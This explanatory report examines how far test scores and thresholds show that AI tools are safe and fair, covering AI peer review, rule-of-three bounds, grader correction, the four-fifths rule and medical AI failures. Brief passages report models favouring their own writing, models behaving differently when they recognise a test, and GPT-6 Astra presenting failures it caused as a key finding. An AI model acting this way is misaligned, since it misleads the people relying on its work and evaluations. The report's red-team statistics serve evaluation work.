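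The scientists complained most often that the models' reviews didn't reflect what was normal in a field. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for leaving out details that other researchers would need to repeat the analysis. The expert replied that CERN, the European physics laboratory, keeps such material internal and doesn't expect authors to share it. The models also reported that material was missing when it wasn't. Claude complained that a paper on air pollution had not corrected a known bias in climate models, but the paper contained an equation for doing so. However, the models also inspected the researchers' code, which one expert admitted to rarely having time to do.

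Bianchi's critic also had some trouble judging importance. People judged 86 of the confirmed errors it found to be substantive, and it had marked 62 of those as substantive. Anyone who read only the errors it marked as substantive would have missed the other 24.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judgement more directly. Experienced AI safety researchers scored research proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The test used 92 pairs of proposals in which one had scored clearly higher and the researchers were confident. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, picked the higher-scoring proposal in 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers.

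Each model's score had a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, so even Fable 5's score was hard to distinguish from a coin toss. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

The experts' choices are a weak standard, because nobody knows which proposals would have led to good research. Before the discussions and the selection of confident scores, the researchers agreed with one another only an estimated 53% of the time. The 77% applies to unusually clear cases, and human judgement of ordinary proposals may be little better than the AI's. But the experts did much better than the AI on the clear cases, so for now an organisation has little reason to let an AI make the final decision on such questions.

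### Shared errors and self-preference

Adding more AI reviewers helps less than it should, because different models tend to notice the same things. Kim's team paired criticisms of the same paper from different reviewers. Both criticisms made the same point in about 21% of pairs from two AI models and about 3% of pairs from two people. Models that raise the same points are likely to overlook many of the same problems too, although the team measured only what reviewers noticed.

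If the eleven systems in Litvak's ranking had missed errors independently, the chance that all of them would miss a given error would have been about 1 in 6,500, by a rough estimate. Together they would almost certainly have found all 100 errors, but they missed seven. Some of the eleven were versions of the same model, and some errors are harder for every reviewer, so the gap doesn't come only from similar training. Combining different systems still raised the number of errors found from 71 to 93, while running the same model three times found no additional errors.

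A model may also favour its own writing. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had several models rewrite 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI was common, then asked the models to choose between versions. Most models chose their own version over the human one even after the researchers controlled for quality, with a bias of 67% to 82% on the researchers' measure. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés.

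The models' preference for their own text over another model's was less consistent. DeepSeek-V3 showed it strongly and GPT-4o did not. Xu and colleagues reduced the bias against human writing by 17% to 63%, either by telling the model to ignore who had written a résumé or by adding the votes of smaller models that are worse at recognising their own text. The models they tested are now old, so the bias may be larger or smaller in current ones.

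A hospital that uses one model to both draft and review replies therefore risks having a reviewer that is missing the same facts the drafter is missing and rates the drafter's style favorably. A reviewer from a different company should help with both problems, though Kim's overlap figure comes from models made by three different companies.

A human reviewer adds more variety. Kim and colleagues found that a second reviewer raised 26% of one person's criticisms if the second reviewer was another person, and 27% if it was an AI. About a quarter of the AI's criticisms were ones no human reviewer had made, and 82% of those were correct. Replacing one person on a panel with an AI would therefore reduce variety only a little and might add some new points. Replacing the whole panel would reduce it much more. Three AI reviewers together commented on 83% of the parts of a paper that the human reviewers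 had criticised, but made only 46% of the human reviewers' criticisms.

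## What does a passing score prove?

A pass on a few hundred test items can rule out frequent failures but not rare ones. It proves even less if the organisation kept testing until it got a pass, or if the grader missed many failures. These limits apply even when the test items closely resemble real use.

### When nothing goes wrong

Suppose a hospital runs its drafting tool on 300 old messages and finds no hallucinations. If the true hallucination rate is p, each draft has a 1 − p chance of being clean, so the chance that n independent drafts are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

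(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, repeated it for surgeons, some of whom were claiming that their keyhole operations had no deaths or complications. They recommend it for samples of more than 30 cases. For the hospital's 300 drafts, the bound is 1%. If the tool then writes a million replies, the clean test is compatible with up to 10,000 hallucinations.

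The bound is a pessimistic limit, and the true rate may be far lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative", and that analysts should combine the test with what they already know. A hospital with good evidence that similar tools hallucinate in 0.2% of drafts shouldn't plan for 1%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several bounds makes the result even more pessimistic. If staff check the same 300 drafts for ten kinds of error and find none, adding the ten bounds gives 10%, although the bound for an error of any kind is still 1%. But a hospital often knows little about a new model except what the vendor has told it, and then the rule of three is a sensible place to start.

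### How a bad system passes

Most thresholds allow some failures. Suppose the hospital will accept a hallucination rate of 2%, so it lets the tool pass with up to 10 hallucinations in 500 drafts. A tool with a true rate of 3% would produce 15 on average, but the number varies from one test to the next. Under the binomial distribution, the chance of 10 or fewer is 11.5%, so this tool would wrongly pass about one time in nine.

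Retesting makes this much worse. If the vendor can retest with 500 new messages after each failure, the chance of passing rises to 31% within three tests, 46% within five and 70% within ten. This can happen without cheating, since a developer who makes a small, useless change after each failure may sincerely believe that the last one worked.

Testing many versions at once has a similar effect. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions, 19 with a true error rate of 3% and one with a true error rate of 1%. On average, about two of the bad versions pass, and the good one almost certainly does too, so roughly two thirds of the versions that pass are bad.

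Adding more kinds of test helps less if the tests miss the same flaws. Pollanen (2026), in *The Price of Correlated Tests*, considers 500 versions of a model, only 10 of them acceptable. Each version must pass 12 tests, each of which wrongly passes 30% of bad versions and wrongly fails 5% of good ones. If the tests' errors are moderately correlated, 94% of the versions that pass every test are acceptable, but the tests also reject 38% of the good ones. If the correlation is twice as strong, only 62% of the versions that pass are acceptable. These figures come from a mathematical model, not from measurements of real tests, but few developers will know how correlated their own tests are.

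### Requiring the bound to pass

The hospital can guard against a false pass by comparing the threshold with the upper bound on the failure rate instead of with the score. With 500 drafts and a threshold of 2%, it would allow at most four hallucinations. A tool with a true rate of exactly 2% would produce four or fewer only 2.8% of the time. Allowing five would raise that chance to 6.5%, which is more than the 5% the hospital is willing to risk.

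| Tool's true rate | Chance of passing: up to 10 failures in 500 | Up to 4 in 500 | Up to 29 in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 44% | 98% |
| 2% | 58% | 3% | 4% |
| 3% | 11% | 0.1% | Under 0.01% |

The stricter rule nearly eliminates false passes for the 3% tool, but it also rejects a good tool with a 1% failure rate more than half the time. A larger test solves this problem. With 2,000 drafts, the same rule allows 29 failures, and the good tool nearly always passes.

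Some evaluators already calculate such bounds. *READY or Not* (2026) reports an exact 95% lower bound on the success rate for cases that an AI system would handle without review, based on 375 clinical cases held out from development. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) requires a system to show a failure rate below 5% with 97.5% confidence, which allows 11 failures in 400 items, compared with 20 under a rule based on the score alone.

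Even under the stricter rule, repeated testing makes a false pass more likely, because each test adds its own small chance of one. This matters for any tool whose vendor keeps updating the model. In a simulation by deVadoss, a system had to requalify 24 times, and some versions had a failure rate exactly at the limit, which made them unacceptable. When every test had the same 5% allowance for a false pass, at least one unacceptable version passed in 23% of runs. Halving the allowance after each test cut that to 1%, but then only 21% of the acceptable versions passed.

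A third scheme, which restored some of the allowance after each pass, let 92% of the acceptable versions through. About 3% of its passes were wrong, but a third of the runs included at least one wrong pass. A hospital has to decide whether it cares more about never approving a bad version or about rarely using one.

### How far a clean result should change someone's mind

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, approaches the problem through belief. Suppose someone is unsure whether a system produces harmful output at a rate p or at half that rate. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the chance of getting it from the riskier system divided by the chance of getting it from the safer one:

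[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n

A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence for the safer system. Kaur uses 520 prompts, as many as are in AdvBench, a well-known set of harmful requests.

If p is 1%, the riskier system would answer all 520 prompts harmlessly about 0.5% of the time and the safer one about 7.4% of the time, a ratio of 0.07. Someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely should, after a pass, give the riskier one only a 7% chance. If p is 0.1%, the systems would pass about 59% and 77% of the time, a ratio of 0.77. A pass then lowers the chance of the riskier system only from 50% to 44%, because both systems would usually pass.

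Kaur's comparison is demanding because the safer system still fails half as often as the riskier one. But even if the safer system never failed, a clean result would shift the odds by a factor of only 1.7 when the riskier system's failure rate is 0.1%.

In Kaur's comparison, a tester needs 458 clean prompts to shift the odds tenfold if the riskier rate is 1%, 4,602 if it is 0.1% and 46,049 if it is 0.01%. The size of the shift a tester should require depends on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe system would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two possibilities start out equally likely, the tester needs a hundredfold shift, which takes about twice as many prompts. Even 100,000 clean prompts cannot shift the odds twofold if the riskier rate is below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur argues that developers who suspect a danger is that rare should look for other kinds of evidence instead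 of running a bigger test, but doesn't claim that any particular danger is that rare.

A clean result can be stronger evidence than a failure. Kaur correctly calculates that, if a riskier system would produce harmful outputs on 1% of prompts, a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful output. This is easy to misread. Here a single harmful output also counts in the tested system's favour, because the riskier system would have produced about five.

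It is also harder to show that a new version is better than an old one than to put a limit on either one's failure rate. Kaur estimates that a test needs about 3,700 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. AdvBench would detect it only 23% of the time.

### Tests that separate safe from unsafe systems

The same reasoning applies to expert attackers, whose attempts can provide much more evidence than fixed prompts. Suppose a team's attack campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. It would then fail against 10% of unsafe systems and 90% of safe ones, so a failed campaign divides the odds that the system is unsafe by nine.

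Suppose instead that the team would succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of safe ones. Its success rate against unsafe systems is just as high, but five failed campaigns now shift the odds less than one did before. If the two rates were equal, a failed campaign would give no evidence about whether the system is safe.

Kaur chose these rates as illustrations. To measure the real ones, testers would have to try their methods on a system they know is unsafe and on one they know is acceptable. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build systems they know are unsafe but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them. Without that figure, a reader can't tell whether a system passed because it was strong or because the testers were weak.

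### Five hundred items may not be five hundred trials

All these calculations assume the items are independent, meaning that one result doesn't make another more likely. But test writers often produce many variations of the same question, and a model that handles one well will probably handle the others. Kaur applies a standard correction that divides the number of items by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the size of each family of similar items and r is the correlation within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, 520 prompts are equivalent to about 153 independent ones, and the upper bound after a clean test rises from about 0.6% to about 2%. The correction is approximate, but similar items always make a clean result less informative than it looks.

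Experts who try 100 prompts in one campaign, basing each on the last reply, have likewise run one trial, not 100. To get a second trial, someone has to start over without knowing what the first team learned.

Published reports often leave out the details needed to make this correction. Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2 gave four harmful results from 328 prompts, but the testers had collected five responses to each prompt. Readers can use these figures to estimate how many prompts can produce a harmful response, but not how many responses are harmful, which is closer to what users experience. In a preliminary review of nine reports from leading developers, Kaur found only one harm rate published with the exact numbers of failures and trials.

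NIST's report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the questions that could have been in it. A hospital choosing a tool needs to know its generalized accuracy, because the hospital will never receive the same 500 messages again.

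The second figure is also less certain because it includes uncertainty from the choice of questions. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, points out that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A vendor might correctly report that its model beat a rival on the test, although there is no good evidence that it would win on new questions.

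NIST recommends that evaluators say which accuracy they are measuring, choose an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions, but it does not prescribe one formula for every evaluation. It demonstrates a type of statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI system, using results from 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. If its assumptions hold, this approach gives narrower margins of error than a simple average.

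Evaluators can also use the model to decide whether to repeat questions or add new ones. The tested models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems. On one set, which asked about simple data tables, they tended to answer each question consistently but did much better on some questions than others. On the other, which asked whether arguments were logically valid, their answers to the same question varied more. Repeating each question would therefore help more with the second set, while the first needs new questions.

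### Correcting for the grader

A grader that misses failures makes a system look better than it is, and one that raises false alarms makes it look worse. The observed failure rate combines the two: it is the true rate times the grader's detection rate, plus the share of sound outputs times the false-alarm rate. Rearranging gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, and that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states for AI graders:

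true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose the hospital's AI grader catches half of all hallucinations and wrongly flags 0.5% of sound drafts. If it flags 2% of the drafts, the corrected hallucination rate is (2 − 0.5)/(50 − 0.5), or about 3%. With this grader, the tool with a true rate of 3% passes the test, which allows up to 10 failures in 500, about 59% of the time, compared with 11.5% with a perfect grader.

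False alarms can also make a good tool fail. If a grader catches 90% of hallucinations but flags 3% of sound drafts, a tool that hallucinates in 1% of drafts will appear to do so in almost 4% and will nearly always fail.

To use the correction, staff have to estimate the grader's two rates by checking a sample of its decisions, which adds uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how to include this uncertainty in the margin of error. In one of its examples, about 200 human-labelled answers narrowed the range of uncertainty to 10 percentage points. That may be narrow enough to compare models that are right 50% and 70% of the time, but it is too wide to decide whether a tool meets a 2% threshold.

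*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the threshold instead of the score. For the grader that catches half of all hallucinations, a true rate of 2% corresponds to an observed rate of 1.5%. The evaluator then sets the cut-off below 1.5% to allow for uncertainty. If staff had checked the grader on 100 faulty and 2,000 sound drafts, and the grader had then marked 10,000 new ones, the paper's formula would put the cut-off at about 1.1%. Even a perfect tool would have an observed rate of 0.5%, because the grader wrongly flags some sound drafts, so only about 0.6 percentage points would separate a perfect tool from a failing one.

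*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when the detection and false-alarm rates are close. In Wan and colleagues' comparison of graders, OpenAI Moderation caught 27% of the harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 4.5% of the rest. With those rates, an increase in the share of outputs flagged from 4.5% to 6.5% raises the corrected estimate of harmful outputs from zero to almost 9%.

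At the extreme, the correction can't be used at all. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines a company's AI agent that takes food and drink orders. An automatic check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but people who read them found 23 distinct defects. By the rule of three, 100 clean trials would put the failure rate below 3%, but only for failures the check could detect.

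In a set of 220 conversations, the AI grader wrote notes about possible bugs in 125. These notes didn't affect the result, because the company had set the check to fail only for crashes, missing replies and violations of a few fixed rules. A score of zero failures is therefore worth little until someone has confirmed that the check can fail a bad output, for example by planting a few errors.

### Small groups and bias thresholds

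A test large enough for a whole population may be far too small for the groups within it. Suppose 25 of the hospital's 500 test messages come from patients who speak a minority language. If the tool makes no errors on those 25, its true error rate for the group could still be as high as 11%.

A threshold for bias has to compare such groups, so it can miss real bias or flag bias that doesn't exist. Suppose the tool's error rate is 4% for everyone. In a group of 25, there is about a 26% chance that it will make at least two errors, an observed rate of 8% or more. If the hospital checks ten groups of that size, there is a 95% chance that at least one will show at least twice the true error rate.

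If the tool really is biased, with a 12% error rate for the group, it will still make no more than one error about 18% of the time, and the group will then look no worse off than everyone else. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 4% and 8%, the hospital would need about 550 messages from each group.

An overall threshold can hide even a large difference in failure rates between groups of users. deVadoss calculates the results for a system that fails 15% of the time for 1% of users and 2% of the time for the rest. Its overall failure rate is 2.1%, and it passes a 400-item test with a 5% limit 85% of the time. It passes a 1,600-item test almost every time, because a larger sample estimates the overall failure rate more precisely and that rate is below the limit.

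To show that the system meets the limit for the small group, testers need about 312 items from that group. If they sampled users at random, they would have to collect about 31,200 items to get them. Seeking out the group takes much less work, but the testers must choose which groups to check before they see the results. Otherwise they can find an apparent bias, or an apparent absence of one, by trying enough groups.

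### Claims at common test sizes

The second column gives the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate after a test with no failures. The third gives the most failures a test can have and still show, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below 2%. Both columns assume a single test, independent items and a perfect grader, so most real tests support weaker conclusions than the table suggests.

| Items | Upper bound if none fail | Failures allowed for a 2% limit | A good result can support | It cannot support |
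|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | None is enough | "It fails less than one time in 30" | "It fails less than 2% of the time" |
| 300 | 1% | 1 | "It fails less than 2% of the time" | "It fails less than once in 1,000 uses" |
| 500 | 0.6% | 4 | "It fails less than 1% of the time", if at most one item fails | "It works equally well for a group that makes up 5% of users" |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 29 | "It fails less than once in 500 uses", if none fail | "It fails half as often as the old version", if the old rate was 1% |
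| 10,000 | 0.03% | 176 | "It fails less than once in 1,000 uses", if at most four items fail | "It will not cause a one-in-100,000 disaster" |

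## Do passing scores predict behaviour in use?

A passing score predicts behaviour in use well only when the test closely resembles that use, and few published tests do. A very large test with perfect grading gives a precise score, but it can still measure the wrong thing.

A patient-portal tool's test score could fail to predict what happens in use for four reasons, all of which may apply at once. The hospital may want safe replies but count only invented facts, so its test misses other unsafe replies. It may test on last year's messages, although patients write differently once replies arrive within minutes. The vendor may have tuned the tool to messages like those in the test. The hospital may also have chosen a 95% threshold because it is a round number, without working out how much harm the other 5% would do.

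### What benchmarks leave out

Construct validity is how well a test measures what its designers say it measures. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks, or standard tests, for language models. About 78% came with a definition of what they measured, but almost half of those definitions were contested, "harmlessness" being a typical example. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

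Many benchmark designers also used whatever questions were available, relying on them entirely in 12.3% of cases and partly in another 27.0%. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score would not predict how well a model calculates with larger ones.

The review shows that many benchmarks have weak designs, but the reviewers did not compare scores with behaviour in use, so it does not show that the scores predict badly. The benchmarks date from 2024 or earlier, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, still finds similar problems. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, of eight benchmarks the group had recently examined, it graded one as verified and three as flawed, and lacked the information to judge the other four.

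Developers can also raise a score without making the system better in use. In Bean's review, 42.6% of benchmarks reused items from older ones, and published items can end up in a model's training text. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares training a model for a benchmark to teaching a student for the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. A hospital can limit tuning to its test by keeping the test messages from the vendor and replacing them regularly.

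### Grading that rewards guessing

Even with ideal questions, a benchmark's marking scheme can favour the wrong model. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its rubric may rank an honest "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

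Suppose two models can each correctly answer 600 of 1,000 questions and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the other 400 correctly. If one model abstains on those 400 and the other guesses, the one that guesses will get about 80 right and 320 wrong.

| Scoring rule | Cautious model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point for a right answer, no penalty | 600 | 680 |
| 1 point lost for a wrong answer | 600 | 360 |
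| 3 points lost for a wrong answer | 600 | −280 |

Under the usual rule, a hospital that required 650 points would reject the model that never makes a false statement and approve the one that makes 320 false ones.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some level t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is:

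p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is zero when p, the chance of being right, equals t, the stated confidence threshold, so answering beats abstaining only when p is above t. At t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). An answer with an 80% chance of being right then earns 0.2 points on average, and one with a 60% chance loses 0.6. Awarding 0.75 of a point for "I don't know" instead of penalising wrong answers creates the same incentive on a different scale.

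Ideally, the penalty for a wrong answer would reflect the harm it does. Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical for a general benchmark because the harm differs from one use to another. A hospital has less reason not to set the penalty this way, since it is testing for one use and can estimate the harm a wrong answer would do there.

The argument explains why developers who compete on these benchmarks have little reason to teach a model to abstain, but not how much hallucination would disappear if the scoring changed. Developers can also train models to hallucinate less whatever the public benchmarks reward, and some appear to have done so. In September 2026, the commercial testing firm Signal65 reported how often models invented answers to questions that the supplied documents could not answer. Claude Fable 5.1 did so for 0.7% of them, Claude Opus 5 for 7.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol for 10.3%.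 A model could score 0% by refusing every question, but Fable 5.1 also completed 276 of 280 longer jobs in the same evaluation.

Other tests give very different rates, partly because they covered different models. But changing only the definition or instructions can alter the rate about sevenfold or more. In Allaf and Ozcan's orthodontics test, counting only hallucinations that could change treatment cut the rate from 89.8% to 13.0%. A warning in the instructions cut GPT-5's rate on invented medical details from 65% to under 8%.

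A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise a hallucination rate below 1%. If the rate came from a test like Signal65's, it would be relevant to a portal tool that looks up answers in the patient's record, but it would be a poor predictor of how the tool responds when a patient misremembers the name of a drug.

### The four-fifths rule

The best-known threshold for bias is the American four-fifths rule, from guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978. The agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four fifths of the rate for the group selected most often. If an employer shortlists 60 of 200 men (30%) and 21 of 100 women (21%), the ratio is 0.70, which is below the threshold. Shortlisting three more of the women would raise the ratio to 0.80, and the employer would pass.

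Dan Biddle's *Adverse Impact and Test Validation* traces the 80% threshold to a compromise on a Californian panel in the early 1970s, where some members wanted 70% and others 90%. The result also depends on whether one compares pass rates or rejection rates. If a first screen passes 99% of men and 90% of women, the ratio of pass rates is 0.91, well above the threshold, yet the screen rejects women at ten times the rate of men. Employers who treat 0.80 as a guarantee of fairness misread the guidelines, which allow smaller differences to count as adverse impact if they are statistically and practically significant.

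An employer who chose applicants at random would usually pass too, given enough applicants, because the rule measures equality of outcomes and not whether the employer chose the right people. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models choose the better candidate in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*. They used 186 real job descriptions to build pairs of résumés in which one candidate had all the other's relevant qualifications and some extra ones. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better candidate in 96% of pairs on average, but many of the nine models fell short of 95%, and they did worse when the two résumés were similar.

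The researchers also gave the models pairs of equally qualified candidates. The models often picked one instead of reporting a tie, and for software engineering jobs some of them favoured Black and female candidates. Newer models now exist, and larger ones generally did better. But the comparisons were easy, because real candidates usually each have some advantage over the other. A model that fails them is unfit for the job, but passing is only a minimum standard, as Castleman and colleagues stress.

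New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The law requires employers who use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish the ratios. It sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

Reviews of the law have found few audits and weak enforcement. For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among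 the same companies. An employer with an unfavourable ratio has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply, so the published audits probably look better than the unpublished ones would.

### Fairness criteria that conflict

An organisation that wants a better threshold for bias has to choose among definitions of fairness, because it usually can't satisfy them all. In the invented example below, a lender uses an AI to reject applicants who are likely to default. More people in group A would default, perhaps because they have lower incomes.

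| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would default | 400 | 200 |
| Would default, and rejected | 320 | 160 |
| Would repay, but rejected | 80 | 40 |
| Share of defaulters the AI rejects | 80% | 80% |
| Share of rejected applicants who would default | 80% | 80% |
| Share of good borrowers the AI rejects | 13.3% | 5% |
| Share of applicants approved | 60% | 80% |

The AI treats the two groups identically by two measures. It rejects the same share of defaulters in each group, and a rejection is equally likely to be justified in either. Yet it is more than two and a half times as likely to reject a good borrower from group A as one from group B. With the necessary information, the lender could remove this difference by wrongly rejecting only 30 good borrowers in group A instead of 80. But then 91% of its rejections in group A would be justified, compared with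 80% in group B, so the groups would no longer be equal on the second measure.

Alexandra Chouldechova proved in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) that this conflict is unavoidable. If p is the share of a group who would default, v is the share of rejections that are justified and c is the share of defaulters whom the AI rejects, then the share of good borrowers it rejects must be:

[p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − v)/v] × c

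If v and c are the same for both groups and p differs, the result must also differ, unless the AI makes no wrongful rejections. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for systems that give each person a risk score. Their result holds unless the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. Here, even a perfect AI would approve 60% of group A and 80% of group B, a ratio of 0.75, which is below the four-fifths line.

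The theorems concern exact equality, and a system can come close on every measure when the groups' base rates are similar. When the base rates are far apart, the organisation has to decide which mistake matters most. A hospital that uses AI to spot urgent messages might reasonably insist that it catch urgent symptoms at the same rate in every group, and tolerate more false alarms in one group, because a missed heart attack is much worse than an unnecessary phone call. A lender has less reason to tolerate false alarms, since each one denies somebody a loan. Either organisation should also ask where its base rates come from. If past lenders charged group A higher interest, the higher payments may have caused some of the group's defaults.

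### Medical AI outside the test

The sepsis model sold by Epic, the medical-records company, is a well-known example of a tool that did well in its developer's tests and worse elsewhere. It was meant to warn staff early of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic's documentation reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

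In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on about 38,000 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine and found an AUC of 0.63. At a recommended alert level, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the alerts were correct, so staff would have to evaluate about eight patients to find one case.

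A different mix of patients can't explain the whole problem, because the score also depended on which predictions the researchers counted. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, also at Michigan, found an AUC of 0.87 when they included predictions from the entire stay. It fell to 0.62 when they used only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to about chance when they excluded those made after doctors had begun to act on a suspicion. The model seems to have picked up signs that doctors were already worried, such as the tests they ordered. A test that includes those later predictions measures whether the model agrees with doctors, but hospitals buy the model to warn them. Epic has since overhauled the model.

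Regulators still clear medical AI on limited evidence. Most AI devices reach the American market by a route that requires the maker to show similarity to an existing product, often without a trial on patients. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 devices cleared up to November 2024. Sixty of them, about 6%, were recalled a total of 182 times, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, and recalls were more common among devices without reported clinical validation.

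A recall shows only that someone noticed a fault, which may not be in the AI, and some of the 94% of devices without a recall have never been checked closely. Incident reports have similar limits. In February 2026, Reuters reported that American regulators had received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and injuries involving a navigation system for sinus surgery since its maker added AI, compared with fewer than ten in about three years before that. The reports are unconfirmed, and more surgeons may have been using the system, so they justify an investigation but don't establish a failure rate.

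Good test results sometimes carry over into practice. Cancer detection rose in routine Danish breast screening after AI was introduced, much as it had in the Swedish trial. That trial tested the whole process, including the radiologists, on women who came for screening, which is far closer to everyday use than running a model on stored files.

### Level on a benchmark, far apart at work

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) compares a benchmark score with performance on real work. Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, but on the real tasks Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Neither met the full standard on any task.

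An average can hide differences that matter to a particular buyer. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee breaks down the index for two slightly older models. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, but trailed it on software engineering, 164 to 167. A company that wanted a model to write software and chose by overall score would have bought the one that scored lower on software engineering.

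The average score on real tasks can also mislead. In an earlier round of the same exercise, in October, the two leading models each met 65% of the grading criteria, and Hong, Burnham and Bye argue that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. One such mistake can make a report useless even if it meets most of the criteria. But Epoch had dropped a basic chart-drawing task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt, so the average understates how much of Epoch's work AI can do.

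The 17-point gap comes from a few tasks at one organisation. The October round had 11 tasks, so a model could gain 17 points by getting full marks on two where its rival scored almost nothing. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), another test of professional work, reverses the order. It ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as law, finance and chip design, although it found the model weak at software engineering. Epoch's result therefore gives little reason to think Fable 5.2 is better at work in general, though it is good evidence that models tied on an index can differ in how useful they are to a given employer.

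Using realistic tasks is not enough to make test scores predict behaviour in use. Epoch AI observed in February 2026 that GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on GDPval, an OpenAI test built from real job tasks, while AI's effect on the economy remained muted. The Remote Labor Index is a harder test, in which human evaluators judge whether a client would accept an AI's work on an entire freelance project. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, GPT-5.5, a later model than GPT-5.2, produced acceptable work on 6.3% of projects and Claude Fable 5 on 15.8%. Many of the projects involve animation, audio and 3D design, which may suit language models less than office documents do. The best result was 2.5% when the index first appeared, so these scores may not stay low.

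A hospital can check how well its test predicts errors in use by scoring several versions of its tool on the test, then having experts judge a random sample of the drafts each version writes in use. If the versions with better scores also make fewer errors, the test is worth keeping. If not, raising the pass mark won't help, and the hospital needs a different test.

### Deciding whether a threshold has been met

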